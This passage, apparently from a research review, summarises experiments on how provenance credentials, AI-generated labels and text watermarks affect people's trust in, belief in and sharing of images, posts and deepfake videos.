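An early experiment suggests that viewers misread these failures. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) showed 595 people in the US and UK a mock Twitter feed of nine posts, each with a picture or video. Participants rated on five-point scales how much they trusted the picture or video and how much they agreed with a claim about it, such as that a photograph showed a meteor falling into a volcano. They then saw a diagram of the credential icon and the panel it opens, and rated the same posts again with credentials attached.

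About half the participants saw only intact records. The others saw a mixed feed, in which some records were marked "incomplete" or "invalid", and were not told what these words meant. The table shows how average ratings changed once the credentials appeared.

| Record | Trust, true claim | Belief, true claim | Trust, false claim | Belief, false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, like all others in the feed | +0.05 | +0.02 | −0.24 | −0.35 |
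| Intact, in a mixed feed | +0.19 | +0.20 | −0.15 | −0.25 |
| Incomplete | −0.53 | −0.45 | −0.66 | −0.86 |
| Invalid | −1.14 | −1.24 | −0.68 | −0.57 |

Credentials helped most with composites, which combine two or more pictures, because the panel displayed the originals. One composite had an intact record in every feed, and average belief in its false claim fell from 3.09 to 2.17 on a scale where 1 was the right answer. Trust in that composite fell by 0.75 points, less than the 1.14-point drop for truthful posts with invalid records.

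For the few posts tested, it is well established that an invalid record reduces trust in an honest post. Trust in a genuine news picture fell by 1.13 points more among people who saw it with an invalid record than among those who saw it with an intact one. Rating a post twice can't explain this gap, because the researchers assigned people to feeds at random. The benefit of credentials for composites is less certain, because no group rated the posts twice without credentials, though a second look alone is unlikely to account for such a large drop in trust.

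Some distrust was reasonable, since "invalid" in this experiment meant that someone had tampered with the record. But an incomplete record also lowered belief in true claims, and it may mean only that an editor resized the picture in a program that doesn't support provenance records. Feng and colleagues conclude that people confused the reliability of the record with the reliability of the picture, although participants rated their own understanding of the display at 4.11 out of 5 on average. Several participants asked for traffic-light colours, with red for untrustworthy content. The researchers were wary of this because the colours in the experiment described the record rather than the content.

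A record showing that a picture was unaltered may also have made a false caption more believable. Two lifestyle posts contained unaltered pictures, one with a true claim and one with a false claim. The published averages for the pair imply that belief in each claim rose by about 0.2 points. Seeing the claims twice may have contributed, but some viewers probably took the record as evidence that the caption was true.

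Feng and colleagues also varied the icon and tried four names, including "Content Credentials" and "Content History". Neither change significantly affected trust or belief. A couple of participants said they would not have noticed the icon without the diagram.

### Labels on genuine news photographs

*C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, by Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, reports results more favorable to publishers. In late 2024, the researchers showed 6,114 people in the US, UK and Norway previews of six news articles with photographs. Three came from a highly trusted outlet in the participant's country and three from a less trusted one (in the UK, BBC News and The Sun respectively). Beneath the photographs, participants saw no label, a Content Credentials logo, a short list of source details, or a full panel that also described how the outlet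 had verified and edited the picture. The table compares each label with no label on seven-point scales.

| Label | Trust in the outlet | Credibility of its images | Clarity about the image's origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logo only | +0.13 | +0.09 | +0.37 |
| Source details | +0.29 | +0.54 | +1.51 |
| Full panel | +0.50 | +0.77 | +2.01 |

The half-point gain in trust came from a panel that was always open. News organisations in early pilots preferred smaller labels to avoid clutter, but the logo alone had a much weaker effect and produced no gain in the US. Trattner and colleagues accept that the prominent display probably inflated their results.

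Every photograph was genuine, so the experiment tested marks for authentic content but can't show whether labels help people tell real pictures from fake ones. Where details about a photograph weren't public, the researchers supplied their own, and they used the same placeholder text for edits throughout. Trust still rose, so readers evidently respond to a panel of plausible details they can't check. A forger could also use such a panel to gain trust.

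The BBC's own research had mixed results. In a BBC study that was not peer reviewed, the labels increased trust among 83% of participants and 96% found them useful, according to Trattner and colleagues. But *Media Provenance*, a 2024 paper by Bevan, Earnshaw and colleagues, mostly BBC staff, describes the effect in its tests as "primarily neutral", with some gains among people who didn't use the BBC. In a survey of 200 people for the same project, 76% preferred a medium amount of information about an image. Interviewees mainly wanted to know whether anyone had edited the image, verified it or used AI.

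The BBC then ran a live trial on its news site. Its verification team, BBC Verify, attached signed records of its checks to pictures and videos that the public had sent in. Readers could open a panel beneath the picture that listed the checks, and follow a link to the Content Credentials website to confirm that nobody had changed the file. The BBC asked for feedback from readers who used the panel, so the responses leave out everyone who scrolled past it. If the 83% came from these readers, it would overstate the effect on the whole audience.

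Bevan and colleagues don't report how many readers opened the panel. The experiments can't provide that figure either, because Feng and colleagues showed people where to click and the study by Trattner and colleagues had nothing to open. The most important missing number in this research is how often people notice and open a credential unprompted, because a record can't correct anyone's belief if nobody opens it.

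### More detail and credits from creators

Longer AI labels are popular, but they may not change what people do. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*, showed AI-generated images to 105 people, nearly all undergraduates. The shortest label read "AI-generated", a longer one also described the image and named the AI model, and the longest added that the image might not represent real events.

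Participants rated the longest label as the clearest and most informative. But label length made no detectable difference to whether they believed the image or would like it, share it or look for more information. They were more inclined to look for information about images of protests and police than about scenery, whichever label they saw. Every AI image had a label, so the experiment can't show whether any label worked better than none.

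*Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) tested a more ambitious prototype, in which creators state which AI technique they used and why, attach the source image and mark the altered area. Viewers can open these credits, see what an automatic detector found and blur the AI-made parts. Fifteen viewers tried it with nine posts about a conflict between the US and Iran.

In 26 of 135 ratings, viewers were comfortable with the disclosure but had little trust in the picture. Many of Feng's participants did not separate these two judgements. Eleven of the 15 viewers also said that a creator's record of past disclosures helped them assess the creator's reputation. So honest creators may benefit from crediting even when it makes their pictures less believable, as it should for a generated war scene. But the study was small, and viewers used a checklist that told them to open the credits.

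Fifteen creators tested the system's process for entering credits and often filled them in wrongly. They described the same image in different ways, and one chose "audio cleanup" for three still pictures. For an image with no known source, three creators attached links to AI chats from other tasks. A digital signature would protect such entries from later changes but would not make them correct.

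### Tools that ask the reader to check

Some signals have no icon to click, so readers have to take the file or text to a separate tool to check them.

| Tool | Who can use it | Signal found | No signal found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content Credentials website | Anyone | The file has a signed record, which the site checks for changes | The file never had a record, or lost it |
| SynthID check in Gemini | Anyone using Gemini | Google's AI probably made or edited the image | Another company's AI, a lost watermark or a real photograph |
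| OpenAI's image checker | Anyone | An OpenAI tool probably processed the file | Another company's AI, a lost signal or a real photograph |
| Claude Content Checker | Anyone | Claude made or processed the file | Another source, or a lost record |
| Claude text detector | Approved organisations | Claude was probably involved in the text | Another AI, a short or heavily edited passage, or a human writer |

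Because each company's checker finds only its own marks, a negative result is only weak evidence that a picture is real. Suppose someone checks 100 suspicious pictures, half of them made with AI, and the tool finds its mark in 20. Of the remaining 80, 30 are AI-made. A reader who takes "no signal found" to mean "real" will be wrong about 38% of the time, down from 50% if they had assumed every picture was real without checking.

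The newest of these signals is the text watermark that Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, announced in August 2026. Like OpenAI's, it is a pattern in word choice that a detector with a secret key can find. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that it works only where several next words would do equally well. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right, so the watermark can't affect the choice. Factual passages and computer code therefore carry less of it, and short passages may carry too little to detect.

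You can't tell from a positive result whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to tidy or translate their own drafts could have them marked as AI. The risk is real for translation, where Claude chooses every word, but much smaller for proofreading, where it changes only a few words and the detector may find nothing.

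Most readers will never see a result from Anthropic's text detector or its file checker. According to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the text detector is in private preview for groups such as regulators, media organisations, fact-checkers and researchers, plus some companies that must check their own output. Anyone can use the free file checker, but the page gives no usage figures. After the Nepal flood, fact-checkers used OpenAI's image tool and published the result, so their readers did not have to upload anything.

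### The people who do click

The best argument for provenance signals is that a few people can check them on behalf of everyone else. Chrome users opened the panel with a site's verified company name about once in 5,000 views. If people opened credentials as rarely, a picture seen a million times would still have its record opened 200 times, perhaps once by a journalist who can warn others. The misreadings that Feng and colleagues found should also be less of a problem for fact-checkers, who know that a missing credential is weak evidence and that an "incomplete" one doesn't imply deception.

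Newsrooms can also use the records before they publish. BBC Verify checks incoming pictures against other sources, the weather and the location, which takes time. A record signed by the camera could replace some of that work. TVBEurope describes newsroom trials of a Sony camcorder that can embed signatures in its video files. An organisation of news publishers has started a list of verified signers to protect established outlets from impostors. Bevan and colleagues describe a Norwegian project that aimed for 80% adoption of C2PA in the country's newsrooms by the end of 2026.

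But specialists can read only the records that exist. In 2025, PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* reported on two weeks with a browser extension that displays credentials. The photography site found the extension "mostly useless" because almost no photographs online had credentials. Camera makers and publications were each waiting for the other to adopt the system. Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones added credentials only to pictures edited with AI, so ordinary photographs carried no proof that they were real. PetaPixel argued that marking real photographs should take priority, since a camera can sign them at the moment of capture, while a forger has every reason to leave an AI mark off.

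Creators might also want a mark for work made without AI, but "human-made" is harder to define than "taken with a camera". In interviews before building the prototype, LeeYouk found that people worried about vague categories and about creators claiming the mark to gain an advantage. One creator, who made magazine-style posts, had used AI to extend images to fit a layout and considered this too minor to disclose. Even a recording of every stroke in a digital drawing could fail to show that the artist was copying an AI-generated picture from another screen.

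## AI labels on true and false posts

An AI label indicates where a picture came from, but people scrolling through a feed mostly want to know whether a post is true. If a study tests only misleading AI images, any label that lowers belief will look like a success, even if readers are confusing origin with truth. Detecting that confusion requires a mix of posts, including AI images that illustrate true claims and real photographs that illustrate false ones. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) tested labels on such a mix in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*.

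### Twenty-four posts and three groups

The researchers used 24 news-like posts, six of each kind. Each post was a short text with a picture, based on cases from fact-checking articles.

| Picture | Claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI | False | A giant octopus discovered off the coast of Bali |
| AI | True | One house left standing after the Los Angeles wildfires |
| Real | False | A new animal species taking over at Chernobyl |
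| Real | True | Kim Jong Un on a roller coaster with a British diplomat |

The Nepal flood produced both of the awkward combinations, in the mine video and the AI picture of the surviving house.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues paired AI images with true claims by taking images that had circulated with false captions and rewriting the captions. For example, one AI image showed a pink dolphin supposedly seen in the Philippines, and its new caption was about how rarely people have spotted pink bottlenose dolphins.

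The paper reports 1,354 valid participants, half from the US and half from the EU. CASA's *AI Labels in Practice*, a press item from a security research centre in Bochum, gives the number as 1,342. One group saw no labels. A second saw an "AI-generated" label on every AI image and on nothing else. In the third group, some AI images had no label and some real photographs had one. After looking at each post, participants answered a yes-or-no question about its claim, such as whether a giant octopus had been discovered off Bali, and rated how sure they were.

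### False belief moved from AI images to real photographs

The main analysis compared the group without labels with the two label groups combined.

| Post | Belief in the claim when labels were in use | p |
|---|---|---|
| AI image, false claim | Fell from 17.9% to 15.1% | < 0.001 |
| AI image, true claim | Fell by about 4 percentage points | < 0.001 |
| Real photograph, false claim | Rose by about 3 percentage points | 0.002 |
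| Real photograph, true claim | No clear change | 0.74 |

The first row shows the intended benefit. It means the share of people who correctly rejected these claims rose from 82.1% to 84.9%, or 28 more people in every 1,000.

The two approximate figures follow from the overall averages, and rounding could shift either by about two points. Participants believed 28% of all the false claims with or without labels, so the 2.8-point fall in belief in those with AI images must have been offset by a rise of about the same size for those with real photographs. Belief in true claims fell from 43% to 41%. Nearly all of that fall must have come from the posts with AI images, since belief in true claims with real photographs hardly changed.

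These figures somewhat understate both the benefit and the harm of accurate labels, because the combined groups include AI images that the researchers deliberately left unlabelled. The correctly labelled group rejected more of the claims with AI images, both false and true, than the mislabelled group did.

To measure overall judgement, Höltervennhoff and colleagues used a score called sensitivity. A person who answers "false" to everything will catch every false claim without being able to tell true from false, so counting the fakes she catches isn't enough. Sensitivity compares how often she believes true claims (H) with how often she believes false ones (F):

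d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance on the bell curve. Someone who believes true and false claims equally often scores 0, and someone who believes 84% of the true ones and 16% of the false ones scores about 2. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. The difference is very small, roughly one extra mistake per 100 posts with labels, and only just statistically significant (p = 0.046).

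The labels didn't make people better at judging truth, which the researchers had hoped for, and they didn't change how confident people felt. Koltermann (2026), in *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth*, quotes Höltervennhoff's own suggestion that labels may simply make people more sceptical in general, and so more cautious but no more accurate. But the pattern in the table is more specific, because general scepticism would have lowered belief in the false claims with real photographs, and that belief rose.

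### Is it a mistake to doubt a true claim with an AI picture?

It can be reasonable for a reader to believe a true post less after seeing an AI label. A photograph of a single house standing among burnt ruins is evidence that the house survived. If the reader learns that AI made the picture, she has only a stranger's caption to go on, so she has less reason to believe the claim. Her doubt would be unreasonable only if the label made her believe the claim less than she would have from the caption alone. The experiment could not test this because it had no group that saw captions without pictures.

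The study paired half of its AI images with true claims, so the label gave no information about whether a post was true. Real feeds probably differ. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that most news agencies don't yet illustrate stories with realistic AI images, which suggests that more than half of news-like pictures with an AI label accompany false claims. If so, readers who treat the label as a sign that a claim is false would wrongly doubt fewer true claims than the participants did.

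The harm from real photographs is harder to discount, because even perfect AI labelling leaves miscaptioned ones unmarked, and people believed them more when other posts had labels. Labels reduced belief in AI fakes by about as much as they increased belief in miscaptioned photographs. On these figures, labels would reduce false beliefs overall only if people saw more AI fakes than miscaptioned photographs. That may well not be true after a flood or an earthquake, when old disaster footage resurfaces.

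### Labels that people could not rely on

Participants who saw partly wrong labels believed claims with AI images more often than participants who saw correct labels did, whether the claims were true or false. They took a missing label as a reason to believe the post. Because both groups saw labels, the comparison shows that an unlabelled fake avoids the label's effect. It doesn't show that people believe the fake more than they would on a platform with no labels, which would be a more serious problem.

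Participants seem to have expected errors even where there were none. After the test, the researchers explained that labelling systems can make mistakes and asked whether participants had noticed any. In the group whose labels were all correct, 67% said they had noticed unlabelled AI images, and 49% thought some real photographs were wrongly labelled. The question was leading, but the answers suggest that many people thought they could spot AI images by eye and trusted that judgment over the label.

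Of the 897 people who saw labels, 75.7% still said they would like them on real social media platforms, and 13.5% were against. Before the survey, Höltervennhoff and colleagues held five focus groups with 18 people, most of whom considered labels helpful. One participant foresaw the main problem, worrying that people would "blindly trust" anything without a tag. The popularity of labels is a reason for platforms to offer them, but it is poor evidence that they protect anyone, because the group that mostly approved of them had just judged the posts slightly less accurately than the group that saw none.

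### Implied truth and implied authenticity

Psychologists had seen something similar with fact-checks. In 2020 Pennycook and colleagues put warnings on some of the false headlines in a list and left others unmarked. *Implied Authenticity Effect?* by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan reports that, in the first experiment, belief fell by 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1 for headlines with a warning and rose by 0.011 for headlines without one. This rise is called the implied truth effect. Larger warnings in a second experiment increased both changes, but the ratio between them stayed at roughly three to one.

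Readers who respond this way are partly right. If a fact-checker labels some of the false headlines, the unlabelled ones are more trustworthy as a group than before, though any false headline still among them gains undeserved credibility. With AI labels, the same reasoning applies only to origin. A picture without a label is somewhat more likely to be a real photograph, so a small implied authenticity effect is reasonable. But a real photograph can have a false caption, and the participants who believed the miscaptioned photographs had apparently taken the photograph's authenticity as evidence that the caption was true. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also suggest that labels may draw people's attention to the new danger of AI and away from the older one of misleading captions, but their data can't distinguish between these two explanations.

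Pawelczyk and colleagues tested the implied authenticity effect directly in April 2025 with 877 German Instagram users. Each saw 12 posts, mostly about politics. Six had AI-made or altered images, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring, and six had news photographs of real events. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images, chosen at random, were labeled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated whether the event in each picture had taken place.

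| Images | Change in perceived authenticity (scale from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| AI image labelled "AI-generated" | −0.091 |
| AI image labelled "Misleading" | −0.093 |
| All images without a label | +0.019 |
| Real photographs only | +0.024 |
| Unlabelled AI images only | +0.011 (not significant) |

The rise in belief for unlabelled images was about a fifth of the direct effect. Most of the evidence for it comes from real photographs of events that had happened, so the extra belief was correct. For unlabelled AI images, where extra belief would do harm, the rise was too small to distinguish from zero. The difference between the two rises was also too small to detect, so it is unclear whether belief rose less for unlabelled fakes than for real photographs.

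None of the real photographs in this study came with a false claim, so it could not have detected the most worrying result from Höltervennhoff and colleagues and does not contradict it. The two studies do appear to disagree about real photographs with true claims, where only the German study found a rise in belief. But a test with yes-or-no answers could easily have missed a change of two points in 100.

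A rough estimate from the German figures is that labels reduce misplaced belief in AI images overall once a platform labels more than about 17 in 100 of them. This assumes that each label lowers misplaced belief in an AI image by 0.091, and that the presence of labels raises it by 0.019 for each AI image the platform misses. If the platform labels only 10 in 100, misplaced belief falls by a total of 0.91 for those 10 but rises by 1.71 for the other 90. The estimate is only a guide, because half of the AI images in the experiment were labelled, and people who rarely see a label may draw no conclusion from its absence. It also leaves out miscaptioned photographs, and including them would raise the threshold. Even so, it suggests that a platform doesn't have to label nearly all AI fakes to reduce belief in them overall, though people may believe the unlabelled ones more.

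When Pennycook and colleagues marked some true headlines as "verified", warnings on other headlines no longer made the unmarked ones more believable, presumably because readers stopped taking a missing mark as a sign that a headline had been checked and found true. A "taken with a camera" mark might do the same for pictures, but real photographs with false captions would also qualify for it.

### Labels on headlines and science posts

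Experiments with text have had more varied results. Altay and Gilardi (2024), as summarised by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, found that AI labels made people trust headlines less, even when the headlines were true or written by humans. Participants assumed that AI had written the whole article. The study found no effect on unlabelled headlines, unlike the experiments with images. Li and Yang (2024), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy*, compared labels on accurate and inaccurate articles and found no significant effect on perceived accuracy or credibility.

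In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang found that labelling posts as AI-generated made true posts less credible and false posts more credible, which Lin calls a "truth-falsity crossover effect". They used the language model GPT-4 to turn rumours into posts in the style of the Chinese network Weibo, some repeating the rumour and some debunking it. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts*, 433 people each rated the credibility of eight posts, some of which had a red notice at the top saying that the content "was detected as being generated by AI".

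If that held generally, AI labels on science posts would be worse than useless. But there are reasons to wait for a replication. Each participant saw only eight posts, about two for each combination of truth and label, so a couple of unusual posts could have a large influence. The result also conflicts with the image experiments, in which labels lowered belief in false posts. The experiments do agree that labels lowered belief in true posts. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025) reports a similar loss in an experiment with 1,500 people and public health messages. Messages that disclosed the use of AI at the start were less credible, and people retained 17% less of the information. But an organisation that hid its use of AI and was found out later lost much more trust.

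Part of the disagreement probably arises because a label means different things on pictures and text. A label on a picture removes evidence for somebody else's claim, while a label on a text identifies AI as the author of the claim, so the reader's reaction depends on what she thinks of AI as an author. Some people may regard it as careless and others as better informed than the average Weibo user. Results could therefore also vary between countries and over time, as people's experience of AI changes.

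A label's wording affects how people react in some comparisons but not in others. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* reports that people found messages labelled "AI-generated" less credible than ones labelled "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced". But the German participants reacted almost identically to "AI-generated" and "Misleading". These findings would both make sense if readers care how much of the work AI did and treat any label implying that it did everything as a warning. If so, a photographer who used AI to remove a lamp post could lose as much credibility as a forger under the label "made with AI", which C2PA objects to as vague.

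Some differences may also be due to chance. Pawelczyk and colleagues compare the 0.27 standard deviation drop in belief they found with an American experiment from December 2023, in which the "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.14, about half as much. The margins of error overlap, though, and the American experiment used only misleading images, so participants had no real photographs for comparison.

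### Participants who knew what to look for

All these effects depend on people seeing the label, and the experiments made that easy. Höltervennhoff and colleagues told participants to identify false posts. The label groups also learned that the platform had a system for labelling AI images, and saw an example before they began. Participants worked at a desktop computer and typically finished in ten minutes, which allows up to 23 seconds for each post. People on social media usually spend only a few seconds on a post, so the results are weak evidence of how often they would notice a label there.

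The focus groups suggest that fewer people notice AI labels. Most of the 18 participants said the labels had played no significant part in their time online, and some had never heard of them, although the largest platforms had been using them for months. The group was small, but its members were more interested in technology than most people, so the average user is unlikely to have noticed the labels more than they did.

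Across the whole population, real effects are probably smaller than the measured ones, because a label that nobody notices can neither warn people about an AI fake nor lend credibility to a miscaptioned photograph. But for someone who does notice a label, the effect could be larger than in the experiment. Participants had been told to look for falsehoods, which made them suspicious from the start. Even without labels, they answered "false" to nearly two-thirds of the posts, when only half were false, and rejected more than four in five of the false claims with AI images, so labels could add little. Someone looking at friends' holiday photos on Instagram isn't checking for falsehoods, and a label she noticed might change her mind more often.

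## Whether labelled content still persuades

The experiments with true and false posts asked people whether a claim was correct. Persuasion is a separate outcome, and a label can affect one without the other. A reader may believe a label saying that AI wrote an argument and still come to support the policy it argues for, and a viewer who knows a video is fake may still think worse of the man in it.

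### Policy arguments credited to an AI

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an argument for one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes. They chose policies on which few people had firm views, because a label can weaken a message only if the message would otherwise persuade. According to a 2025 preprint of the study, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the arguments, using evidence and expert endorsements, and the researchers corrected only factual errors. One group read that an "expert AI model" had generated the argument, another read that a policy expert had written it, and a third was told nothing about the author.

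The arguments raised support by an average of 9.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Of the people who were told who wrote the argument, 92% believed the label. Yet support rose by almost the same amount with the AI label as with no label (a difference of 0.1 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to +2.0). The AI label also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the argument was or whether they would share it.

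The study found no clear effect of the label and was large enough to rule out a large one. At most, the label could have removed 1.7 of the 9.7 points of persuasion. However, 31% of the people who saw no label already thought AI had written the argument, so the label changed the beliefs of only about two readers in three. Adjusting for this raises the upper limit to about 2.7 points, still less than a third of the total. Of the groups the researchers examined, only older participants showed an effect. Arguments labelled as AI-written persuaded them 3.1 points less than arguments labelled as human-written.

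The label called the model an expert "trained in U.S. policy". Platforms don't praise the AI in their labels, and the word "expert" may have offset some distrust. A survey experiment with a nationally representative probability sample of 3,861 people gives this some support. An AI label on a news article about a proposed policy made the article seem less accurate and reduced interest in the policy, but did not change support for it. Both experiments found no effect on support, but their results differ on perceived accuracy. The news article experiment is weaker evidence that labelled content still persuades, because the article may have persuaded few readers even without a label.

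### Confessions that viewers knew were fake

An argument may be sound whoever wrote it, but a video of a confession is worthless as evidence if the person never confessed. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether people discount such a video when they know it is a deepfake, a realistic fake made with AI.

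In the first two of three experiments, Americans watched what looked like secret footage of a fictional local official, John Carter, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. The researchers had used software to swap one actor's face for another's. Before the video, some participants read that it had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video", while others read only a general reminder that deepfakes exist. A control group watched a version in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the incriminating words. In the third experiment, British participants watched an AI-generated video of a fictional vegan influencer confessing that she had been seen eating meat.

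Participants rated the person's guilt from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes") and explained their answer. The table shows how many thought the person was guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| What participants saw | Official, second experiment | Influencer, third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Fake video, no warning | 32 of 37 (86%) | 49 of 56 (88%) |
| Fake video, general reminder | 25 of 40 (63%) | Not tested |
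| Fake video, specific warning | 16 of 34 (47%) | 28 of 50 (56%) |
| Video with the confession obscured | 5 of 48 (10%) | Not tested |

In the second experiment, the fake confession raised the average guilt rating by 2.4 points without a warning and by 0.9 points with the specific warning, so the warning removed more than 60% of the effect. But anyone who fully accepted the warning should have chosen the midpoint of the scale, "impossible to say".

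Disbelief in the warning can't explain all of the video's remaining influence. Across the three experiments, 129 people read a warning and afterwards said the fake video was a deepfake, but 64 of them still relied on it to conclude that the person was guilty. Not all of them were contradicting themselves, though. The researchers grouped "maybe", "probably" and "definitely" together when they analysed people's explanations, and a viewer can consistently think a video is maybe fake and the person in it is maybe guilty.

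The fictional setting is a larger problem. Participants judged an invented man in an invented story, and a fake video was almost all they knew about him. Some may have answered as they would about a character in a film. Clark and Lewandowsky found no sign of this in participants' explanations but accept that they can't rule it out.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in the UK. Participants read a 399-word briefing about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake of a woman who claimed to have seen a local politician driving the car. People who were warned before the video blamed the politician less than those who were not, but still more than those who had read only the briefing. In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the woman either as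 a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. Even together, the warning and the unflattering introduction removed only about half of the video's effect.

Some of the remaining suspicion may have been reasonable, because viewers were told only that the content was "likely to be false". A viewer who thought there was a one-in-five chance the warning was wrong had some reason to suspect the politician. But the evidence that labelled deepfakes influence people no longer comes from just one experiment with a few dozen people per group.

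### "Generated using AI" and "could mislead people"

The deepfake warnings were blunter than most AI labels, which describe only how a picture was made. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) calls these process labels and distinguishes them from harm labels, which warn that a picture may mislead viewers. The paper compares the two in experiments with 3,223 and 4,356 Americans in late 2023.

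Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had already identified as misleading. Some saw no label. In the first experiment, the others saw one of four labels: "AI-generated", "artificial", "manipulated" or "false". In the second, the label said how the image was made ("generated using artificial intelligence" or "edited or digitally altered"), that it "could mislead people", or both. Participants said how likely they were to share the post or react to it in other ways. After an unrelated task, they rated their belief in the post's claims.

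Every label reduced belief, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. That is enough to move a typical person from the middle of the unlabelled group to about the 40th percentile. In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations and "manipulated" lowered it by 0.27. In the second, a label that mentioned both AI and the risk of being misled lowered it by 0.34.

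Intentions changed less. This table gives the effects in standard deviations, with the average for all labels including "AI-generated".

| Intention | "AI-generated", first experiment | All labels, first experiment | "AI-generated", second experiment | All labels, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | −0.04 | −0.15 | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Like | −0.02 | −0.17 | −0.03 | −0.09 |
| Comment or reply | +0.03 | −0.07 | +0.03 | −0.03 |
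| Look for more information | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.08 |

The plain "AI-generated" label, the wording closest to what several large platforms used, had no statistically significant effects. The experiments therefore suggest that such labels make people doubt a misleading post without making them much less willing to share it. People also share posts because they find them funny or relevant, and a label that lowers belief doesn't remove those reasons.

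The case for harm labels is weaker than the first experiment suggests. Judging from the averages, labels other than "AI-generated" lowered willingness to share by about 0.19 in the first experiment but only 0.12 in the second, where the "AI-generated" label lowered it by 0.07. Many of the individual effects on engagement in the second experiment were also no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

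*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports a larger set of experiments, in which 11,044 people judged political news posts. Origin labels on AI images made people less willing to share the posts, including those with true claims. So it isn't settled whether origin labels change intentions to share, but any effect seems modest.

### Likes and views on real platforms

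The largest analysis of platform records, which show what people do rather than what they say they would share, is *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024). It compared TikTok posts from before and after the platform made creators disclose AI-generated content, using 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts. Posts that disclosed AI received 7% to 8% fewer likes and about 7% less engagement overall, according to *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement* in the newsletter Science Says.

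This seems to contradict the near-zero effects that Wittenberg and colleagues found, but their survey may have been too small to detect a 7% fall in likes. Also, TikTok users often feel attached to the creators they follow, whereas the survey participants saw a single misleading post. In the published version of the TikTok research, Carney and colleagues used eight experiments to look for the cause and concluded that disclosure weakened people's sense of connection with the creator, partly because they assumed the creator had made less effort. Doubts about quality and a general dislike of AI did not explain the fall, which was smaller when the disclosure signalled more effort.

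A fall in likes is therefore poor evidence that labels protect people from deception. A viewer who skips an AI-made dance video because it looks lazy may still believe an AI-made picture of a flood.

An experiment from Copenhagen Business School fits the same explanation. Sørensen's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* reports that almost 700 people viewed posts labelled as human-made, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. The "AI-generated" label reduced emotional engagement by about 46 percentage points for emotional posts, such as a travel influencer's sunset, and by about 27 points for informative ones. The "AI-enhanced" label reduced it by roughly half as much in each case. These effects are far larger than the fall on TikTok, perhaps because participants could hardly miss the label and because the study measured emotional engagement rather than likes. Michael Wessel, one of the researchers,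 said Meta's figures showed that only about 0.006% of users engaged with its AI labels. People can read a label without clicking on it, but the figure gives little reason to expect effects this large in a feed.

Other field data are mixed. *The Impact of AIGC Disclosure Policy on Video Consumption and User Engagement* (Li, Dang and colleagues, 2025) compares categories with many AI videos and categories with few, before and after a large video platform introduced a disclosure policy. Plays and likes for AI videos fell after the change. But labelled AI videos received more engagement than unlabelled ones, which the researchers tentatively attribute to honesty easing viewers' distrust. Another possible explanation is that creators who disclose AI make better videos. A separate comparison of labelled and unlabelled videos on TikTok and YouTube Shorts found mostly negligible differences, except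 that labelled TikTok videos had a higher median number of views.

None of these field studies assigned labels at random, so they can't fully separate the effect of a label from differences between the posts. A randomised trial registered as *An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags* could separate them better. It is designed to assign tags such as "Pure AI" and "Human-AI Collaborative" to content on a large knowledge-sharing platform and record clicks, likes and credibility ratings, but the registration gives no results.

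If honest creators lose some of their audience because of labels, they may stop disclosing, as Rijsbosch and colleagues point out. Clear wording might reduce that loss. Gong, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that conflicting information made people uncomfortable and led them to disengage from content, and they warn that ambiguous AI labels may reduce engagement in the same way.

### Why a believed label may change little

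One explanation is that an argument's strength doesn't depend on who wrote it. A good reason to pay student-athletes is just as good when a machine wrote it. That fits the results from Gallegos and colleagues, whose messages were logical and fact-based. If this explanation is right, labels should matter more when an argument is weak or when readers have to take the author's word for something.

Some evidence supports this prediction. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a 2026 review, describes studies by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this effect. Gallegos and colleagues used only strong, corrected messages, so their experiment can't show how a label affects a weak one.

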